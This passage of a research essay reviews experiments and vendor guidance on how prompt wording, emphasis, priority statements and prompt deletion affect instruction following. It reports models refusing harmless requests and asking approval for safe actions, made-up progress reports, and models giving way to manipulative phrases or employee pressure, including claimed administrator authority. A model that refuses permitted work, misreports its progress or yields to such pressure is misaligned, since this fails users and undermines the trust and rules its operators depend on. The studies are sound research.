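Even the word for the penalty seemed to matter. With a medium-sized penalty, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt called it a "fine" and 28% when it was a "charge". But calling it a "surcharge" gave 60%, which is hard to explain if commercial words make the rule sound optional. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, so some of the difference may be chance.

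### "Never" and other ways to ask for eight words

A cleaner test would keep the meaning fixed and change only the wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They wrote 100 short tasks, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed that requirement in several ways. A program counted the words in each answer. The table gives the average over eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, where N is the required number of words.

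| Instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

"Never" did only 1.8 points better than "Do not" in an otherwise identical sentence, a small difference given the uncertainty in these results. Both did worse than the plain positive instruction. This is good evidence that "never" adds little on its own, at least for word counts, but the experiment didn't test it in capitals or in a prohibition such as one against sharing private data.

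Negative wording isn't always harmful, as the last two rows show. In a separate panel of nine models, Zhan and colleagues also found large differences between positively worded instructions. The models followed the short instruction 54.9% of the time, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" only 36.7%. They followed the worst "avoid" instruction only slightly less often than that, at 33.8%.

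Those two longer sentences have 11 and 12 words, so length can't explain the 11.5-point gap between them. The number comes later in one than in the other, which may matter, though the sentences also differ in other ways. Both use "should" where the short version gives a direct command, which could partly explain why both did worse than the short version.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain all of these effects. Five people judged whether each instruction required exactly N words. All five said yes for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but models followed it 12.2 points less often than the short positive instruction.

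The pattern also changed with the kind of rule. When six models had to use a given keyword exactly once, they succeeded 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the success rates were closer, at 89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6% respectively. But when the rule was to output only valid JSON with certain fields, the order reversed, with the positive instruction succeeding 13.1% of the time and the "avoid" instruction 20.6%.

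A developer therefore can't safely assume that one wording is best for every rule or model. Changing the short positive instruction to "Use no word count except N" reversed nearly a quarter of the pairwise comparisons between models and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

### Saying which rule wins

The largest gains in this section come from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models with one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. Models given only one of the rules followed it 80% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, Llama 3.1 70B followed only the system prompt's rule in 14.2% of cases and GPT-4o did so in 47.0%.

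Those figures rose to 75.8% and 71.4% with what the team calls explicit constraint marking. The team labeled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and added a sentence to the system prompt: "When constraints conflict, follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2." The marking used no all-caps text or words such as CRITICAL. The team also moved the higher-priority rule out of the system prompt, so both rules were now in the user's message. The jump from 14.2% to 75.8% therefore reflects several changes.

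Other versions of the prompt help separate them. The table shows how often each model followed only the higher-priority rule. In the "Must" column, the system prompt's rule began "You must always follow this constraint". In the last two columns, both rules were in the user's message, and the system prompt specified which one took priority. Where there were no labels, the model was told to follow "the first constraint provided".

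| Model | Conflict only | Must | Priority statement, no labels | Priority statement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 33.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 36.6% | 71.4% |

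The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both rules are in the same place. Labels raised the average from 32% to 62%, probably because they made clear which rule the priority statement meant. To follow "the first constraint provided", a model has to identify what counts as a constraint and which came first.

The wording "You must always follow this constraint" also increased every model's adherence, by an average of 9.8 points. This is evidence that strong wording can help, since the rule stayed the same. But the gain ranged from 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 17.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, and no model came close to the rate at which it followed a single rule.

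The gain from "must" was smaller in longer prompts. It averaged 4.7 points when the team expanded each task and rule into a longer passage, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with the phrase than without it. We would expect something like this if long prompts dilute attention. But the expanded rules also used vaguer language, such as "You should aim to", so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of wording.

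All of these figures are for direct contradictions, which are a hard case. A user's message usually doesn't contradict a rule about refunds, so a priority statement would have no conflict to resolve. The six models are also old now.

Okamoto and colleagues tested a priority statement in newer models by adding a line to the purchasing assistant's system prompt saying that it must follow all applicable laws and regulations "regardless of user request". Employees then pressed for a cheaper supplier in nine ways, such as claiming a manager's approval. On average across the nine, the line raised compliance by 76 points in Grok 4.1 Fast but only 7 in GLM 4.7 Flash.

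The priority statement specifies exactly which instruction should win and uses the word "must", but it often failed when the employee said that the order was urgent and that the certified suppliers would take too long. With the small fine and no priority statement, no model complied more than 9% of the time. With the statement, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time and GPT-OSS-120B 45% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 31B never did.

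### Nonsense in front of an instruction

If a phrase such as "This is urgent" changes what a model does, the cause could be its meaning or just the presence of extra text beside the instruction. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They wrote 400 phrases, averaging eight words, that conveyed things like urgency, authority or friendship without changing the task.

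Each test put two incompatible instructions in one user message, such as "argue that remote work improves productivity" and "argue that remote work reduces productivity". Only the second instruction had a phrase before it. Without any phrase, the five open models tried to follow both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. As a control, the team replaced the phrase with nonsense text of similar length.

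The nonsense had a surprisingly large effect on the two Qwen models, which followed only the second instruction in 42% of those cases. They sometimes copied the nonsense into their answers as a heading. With meaningful phrases, they followed only the second instruction 60% and 64% of the time, so much of the effect in these models came from having any text there. Meaning also mattered, because in all five models the rate was 43% to 233% higher with meaningful phrases than with nonsense.

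Some kinds of phrase worked far better than others, and the ranking was similar across models. Among the most effective were direct orders such as "Make this the sole focus right now", claims to be the system administrator, and appeals to return a favor, including reminders that the user had been patient. Hypothetical framings and claims that other AI assistants could do the task were the weakest. Models followed only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of cases with the ten best phrases, compared with less than 11% with the ten worst.

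Emphasis doesn't easily explain why "I've been patient" worked, because the phrase doesn't indicate how important or strict the instruction is. Models may have learned from human writing that people usually honor requests accompanied by such phrases. The experiment didn't measure attention, so it can't rule out that the phrases worked by drawing attention to the instruction beside them.

Applying these results directly to system prompts would be a stretch. The team put everything in the user's message and placed the phrase before the second instruction because its effect had varied much more in that position in earlier trials. The phrase also always favored one instruction over its direct opposite.

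### General appeals, tips and threats

Some developers just ask the model to follow instructions carefully, without emphasizing any particular rule. Dong and colleagues included a prompt like this among the six system prompts they tested on their extended version of IFEval, and it didn't improve performance. The default prompt generally did best, and some persona prompts lowered the share of tasks the model handled reliably by up to 8.2%.

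That result fits with the others. A general appeal doesn't help the model decide which rule matters most or what to do in a conflict, and the model is already trained to follow instructions. The assistant's line about obeying laws "regardless of user request" settles a specific conflict, though it sounds just as general.

People also offer models money or threaten them. Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested this in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025) using difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and engineering. Tips and threats generally had no significant effect on average accuracy, although they could change the results on individual questions in either direction. Because the study measured accuracy on hard questions, it doesn't show whether tips or threats make a model more likely to obey a rule that it is able to follow.

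### What the developers recommend

Developers who wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST" to make earlier models use a tool may find that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it when they shouldn't, according to Anthropic's prompting guide. The guide recommends plainer wording, such as "Use this tool when". Sample prompts on the same page still contain NEVER and DO NOT in capitals, so the advice isn't applied consistently. The warning is mainly about overusing tools and isn't a ban on capitals.

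OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers to use absolute words only for rules that should hold in every case. "Never show one customer another customer's address" would be such a rule. Many requests are already clear, so "Always ask a clarifying question" probably wouldn't qualify, and a model that took it literally would annoy people.

Neither company supports this advice with published measurements, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But the companies can observe many more uses of their models than outside researchers can, and Anthropic's warning describes a specific failure. If the warning is right, emphasis does affect these models' behavior, sometimes too strongly. The popular advice to add CRITICAL to a rule that gets too little attention doesn't account for this.

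Most of the experiments above could not have detected such overuse, because the rule applied in every test. Suppose a support assistant has a tool for looking up orders, and a stronger instruction makes it use the tool on 99% of the questions that need it, up from 90%. A test of only those questions would show an improvement. But if the assistant also started using the tool on 40% of the questions that don't need it, up from 5%, the product could be slower and more expensive overall. Attention steering carries a similar risk, since it made models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

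### If every rule is critical

No published experiment appears to have measured whether emphasis becomes less effective when too many rules have it, though developers often suspect this and it seems plausible. In their 2026 study, Geng and colleagues attached a phrase to only one of two instructions, and the 2025 study gave priority to only one rule in each pair. Neither study shows what would happen if 20 of 40 rules began with CRITICAL.

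Assume, without evidence, that marking a rule CRITICAL adds a fixed amount to its tokens' attention scores, enough to double their contribution to the softmax total. Suppose also that a prompt has ten rules, that each gets 1% of a head's attention, and that the other 90% goes to the conversation and the rest of the prompt. The table compares this case with one in which the ten rules get all of the attention.

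| Rules marked CRITICAL | Weight of a marked rule, if rules start with 10% in total | Weight of a marked rule, if rules start with 100% in total |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 1.98% | 18.2% |
| All ten | 1.82% | 10.0% |

In the first case, marking every rule gives each one nearly as much extra weight as marking it alone, because the added attention comes mainly from other text. In the second, marking every rule changes nothing, because the rules can only draw attention from one another. So dilution alone doesn't imply that emphasis must lose its effect in a long conversation.

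CRITICAL usually means that one rule matters more than the rest. If every rule is marked CRITICAL, the word no longer helps the model decide between them, even if the marked rules keep all their extra attention. A priority statement should be less vulnerable to this, since "follow the privacy rule over the formatting rule" still settles that conflict however many other rules the prompt contains.

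An experiment could separate these possibilities by taking a prompt with 20 rules and marking one, ten or all of them at random. It would need to track the unmarked rules too, since marking some rules could make the model follow the others less. It would also need to include requests where the marked rules don't apply, to catch the overuse that Anthropic describes.

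## Deleting text from working prompts

Developers can also delete text from a long prompt. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported doing this successfully with coding agents. If popular advice is right, the remaining instructions should work better without the deleted text.

### What Anthropic removed

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. He writes that there was "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

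The post gives no word counts, but the newsletter Product Compass captured the prompts that Claude Code sends to different models. According to its *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830 (a 69% cut) with the agent's memory feature on and to 514 (an 81% cut) with it off.

One of Anthropic's reasons for deleting text is that staff, reading transcripts of their own sessions, found requests in which the system prompt, the user and other instruction files contradicted one another. One instruction might say to leave documentation as appropriate and another "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

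Other rules were usually right but wrong for some users. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes fit badly. The new prompt tells Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code, because newer models have better judgement.

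The post never mentions diluted attention. Its closest remark is that earlier models sometimes needed instructions repeated and could be more likely to follow those at the end of the context. The old prompt therefore covered some tools twice, in the main text and in the tool's own description. Poor adherence had made the prompt longer, the reverse of what the popular advice describes.

Anthropic also moved some of the text instead of deleting it. The instructions for code review and verification are now in skills, which are files that Claude opens when a task calls for them. Claude also has to search for the full definitions of some tools before using them. The 80% figure therefore includes text that Claude still reads on some tasks.

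The cut may also have shortened the whole context much less than it seems to. Tool descriptions dilute attention as much as any other text, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 851 lines of them alongside the 169 lines of the September 2025 system prompt. Removing 80% of that system prompt would have shortened the two together by only 13%, though the proportions had probably changed by 2026.

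An unchanged score shows that the deleted text was redundant for the tasks in the evaluation. It doesn't show that the model had ignored the text, since a model can follow a rule without changing whether its code passes the tests. It also doesn't show that the text was weakening the other instructions. If it had been, we might expect the score to rise after the cut, unless the score was already near its maximum or didn't depend much on those instructions. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores or say what the smallest loss it could have detected was, or whether the evaluations checked matters of style, such as comments, which many of the deleted rules were about.

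### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that agents with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10% to 15% higher in a sample of its internal coding evaluations. They also used 41% to 66% fewer tokens in total and cost 33% to 67% less. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks.

The guide doesn't say how many runs the sample contained, how long the prompts were, or whether 10% means ten percentage points or a tenth of the earlier score. It recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the leaner prompts may have differed in content as well as length. No comparison replaced the deleted parts with neutral text to keep the prompt at its original length.

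We also can't infer from the token savings how much text OpenAI removed. An agent normally sends its prompt again each time it calls the model, so cutting 5,000 tokens from the prompt of an agent that makes 40 calls saves 200,000 tokens. An agent also saves tokens by taking fewer steps or reasoning less, and the guide doesn't separate these savings from those of a shorter prompt.

The guide warns that repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user already expects. The extra copies seem to make the rule too strong, which fits poorly with the idea that long prompts make a model overlook its rules.

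OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly says that short prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than long ones describing the process. OpenAI's newer guide, for GPT-6.2, doesn't repeat the figures for lean prompts. It does suggest reconsidering old instructions such as "be concise", but most of its prompting advice is ready-made paragraphs for developers to add.

### Old rules and obedient models

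Several people who write about prompts have noticed that instructions written for older models can make newer ones worse. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that this happens because newer models follow instructions better. The chat prompt for Claude Fable 5 specified how many searches to run for each kind of question, such as one for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced those instructions, about 115 words, with 17 words telling Claude to use as many tool calls as it needs and no more. Breunig speculates that Claude had been following the numbers too literally.

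This is only a guess about one rule, but it fits what the companies say. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can degrade the output. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that examples can constrain newer models because the models are more imaginative than the examples. He also says that early models needed short prompts with many examples, that prompts grew as models got better at understanding them, and that prompts are now shrinking again.

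On this account, deleting a rule helps because the rule had too much influence, whereas diluted attention would mean it had too little. A shorter prompt can work better in either case, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which account is right.

The same guide from Anthropic shows that newer models still need some rules. It includes a paragraph for developers to add when Fable 5 makes unrequested changes, with the instruction "Don't add error handling" for situations that can't happen. Product Compass lists nearly the same rule among those in Claude Code's full prompt that are missing from the stripped prompt for Fable 5. The guide also reports that telling Claude to check every progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated made-up status reports in Anthropic's tests. Claude almost never used a tool for sending messages to the user unless the system prompt told it when to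 do so.

### Where prompts have stayed long

Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt for only some models. In the Product Compass capture, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received the full 2,094-word prompt. If length were the main problem, we might expect these smaller models to benefit from a cut at least as much as the larger ones. Anthropic's explanation, that better judgement makes rules unnecessary, accounts for the difference more easily.

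Prompts for consumer chat products are much longer. The published part of the Fable 5 prompt, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026), is about 22,000 characters, or roughly 3,500 words. It covers topics such as child safety, eating disorders, political arguments and bullet points. It also mentions a reminder that Anthropic can add to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in long conversations.

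The complete prompt is even longer because it includes instructions for tools and optional features. AI World puts it at around 25,000 words, and AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* counts 1,585 lines. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier* describes a leaked copy of 120 KB with definitions for 22 tools. A file of that size would hold closer to 20,000 English words, so the counts may come from different versions.

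| Prompt | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code for Opus 4.8, before the cut | undated | 2,686 words |
| Claude Code for Opus 4.8, after the cut | undated | 514 or 830 words |
| Claude Code for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | undated | 2,094 words |
| Claude chat app for Fable 5, published part | June 9, 2026 | about 3,500 words |
| Claude chat app for Fable 5, with tools | 2026 | around 25,000 words by one count |
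| A startup's shared prompt for GPT-5.6 agents | August 2026 | 29,000 tokens |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), in which an engineer at the startup Ploy describes making the prompt cheaper by caching more of it but doesn't mention shortening it.

Fable 5 therefore runs on a stripped-down prompt in Claude Code and on one several times as long in the chat app, even without counting the tools. A coding agent can often learn what to do from the files around it. A chat assistant might receive any question, and it can't learn Anthropic's policy on song lyrics, for example, from a user's message.

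That policy is a recent addition. Willison (2026) compared the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* and found long new sections on lyrics and copyrighted characters. These sections appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Breunig found that the revision that shortened the rule about searches also expanded a rule about which financial details are sensitive, from 14 words to about 60.

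Long prompts in successful products show that Anthropic, which can test its own models extensively, considers the extra rules worth having. They don't prove that models follow every rule. A company might also keep a rule for legal reasons even if it works only most of the time.

### Deleting tokens automatically

Prompt compression shortens a prompt before the main model reads it, whereas cache eviction removes tokens afterwards. *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small language model to estimate how predictable each token is from the text before it. It deletes the most predictable tokens, because the main model can probably fill them in. The shortened prompt is often ungrammatical. LLMLingua removes more from worked examples than from the instruction and the question, which are more sensitive to deletion.

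On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the team compressed prompts of about 2,400 tokens to about 120, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, compressing the prompts to a seventh of their length lowered accuracy from 70% to 57%. How much text a prompt can lose without losing much accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task.

Most of the deleted text on GSM8K came from worked examples, so the result is weak evidence about a system prompt with 40 different rules. A rule such as "Never promise a refund date" has few predictable words, and deleting "never" would reverse its meaning. Removing 95% of the GSM8K prompt did not raise the score, so the result doesn't look like a recovery from dilution. But any benefit from the shorter prompt could have offset some harm from the lost information.

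### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects include a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contains a description of the code and instructions for agents working on it. An agent loads this file at the start of a session, so the file works much like an extra section of the system prompt. Researchers can delete it and see how the agent's behavior changes.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files for coding agents. On average, the agents solved 59.6% of the tasks without a file, 62.0% with the developers' files and 57.8% with model-generated files. Neither kind of file produced a clear difference from having no file, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised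 costs by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The files strongly influenced what the agents did but had almost no effect on whether they succeeded. Agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code.

Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted one kind of content at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. They also did this on SWE-bench Lite, an older set of 300 tasks.

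| Content removed | Success on the 138 tasks | Cost per task | Success on SWE-bench Lite | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | $0.47 | 54.4% | $0.33 |
| How to run tests | 66.7% | $0.37 | 57.7% | $0.28 |
| Overview of the code | 62.3% | $0.40 | 54.2% | $0.30 |
| Tools and setup | 63.8% | $0.48 | 53.7% | $0.27 |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. But removing the instructions about tests lowered the cost by 21% on the first set and 16% on the second, and both reductions were significant. The instructions had evidently affected what the model did, although success rates alone might suggest that it had never used them.

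The table also shows how easily a test can miss a real loss. Without the overview, GPT-5.2 solved eight fewer of the 138 tasks. That could be chance, or it could be a real drop of about six percentage points, which many developers would want to know about.

Redundancy explains at least some of the missing benefit. When the team deleted all the other documentation from the projects, the generated files improved success by 2.7% on average. Text that had seemed useless became useful once it was the only place to find the information. (The team left Claude Code out of this experiment to save money.)

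The files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between a file's length and either success or cost. This is mild evidence against a penalty for length in this range. However, the longer and shorter files came from different projects, so differences in the code could hide a small effect.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs without the context file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Most tasks were so easy that the agent always passed or so hard that it always failed. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had usually made a programming or design mistake that the file could not have prevented.

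In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, and the result comes from five tasks, so the test needs repeating. But it again shows that a pass rate can stay nearly the same while the model clearly responds to an instruction.

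### A deletion test

A developer can learn much more about a particular prompt by systematically removing parts of it. OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evaluation after each change.

The evaluation should score adherence to each rule separately, because an overall success rate can hide failures on a single rule. It also has to include requests where each rule applies. If 1% of customers ask for refunds, a random sample of 500 conversations will contain about five refund requests. The evaluation also needs some requests where the rule doesn't apply, to catch cases where the model follows it anyway.

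Deletion changes both the content of the prompt and its length. To separate the two effects, the developer can test a third version that replaces the deleted block with neutral text of the same number of tokens. None of the deletions described in this section included that comparison. The earlier test with a duplicated prompt was similar, but its extra text was not neutral.

The table uses invented numbers to show how adherence to the other rules would look in each case.

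| Effect of the block on the other rules | Original prompt | Block replaced with neutral text | Block deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Its length weakens them | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Its content weakens them | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Its content supports them | 90% | 82% | 82% |

Only the second row would support the claim that a longer prompt weakens every instruction. Even then, dilution would be just one possible cause, since irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. Real results will often combine these rows.

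The choice of neutral text matters too, because some kinds of filler did more harm than others in the experiments on padded prompts. Trying two kinds would show whether the result depends on the filler.

Detecting a small drop in adherence takes many answers. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% needs about 435 answers from each version of the prompt. Detecting a drop to 85% takes about 140 per version, and a drop to 75% about 50. These figures apply only if the answers are independent, and repeated answers to the same request are not.

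Khatri simulated this problem for coding tasks. With 17 tasks and three attempts at each, the chance of detecting even a 30-point difference was only 57%. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri concludes that adding tasks is much better than adding attempts. But in the same simulation, going from three attempts to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%, so extra attempts seem well worth running when new tasks are hard to find.

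Removing one block at a time can also mislead when two blocks contain the same rule. Deleting either copy changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but deleting both removes the rule. The developer therefore needs to test the shortened prompt as a whole. When many blocks are tested, some that do nothing will appear to matter by chance, about one in 20 at a 5% significance threshold, so surprising results are worth rerunning with new requests.

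Deleting a rule against a rare but serious failure requires more caution. If a model without the rule reveals no private data in 100 answers, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.
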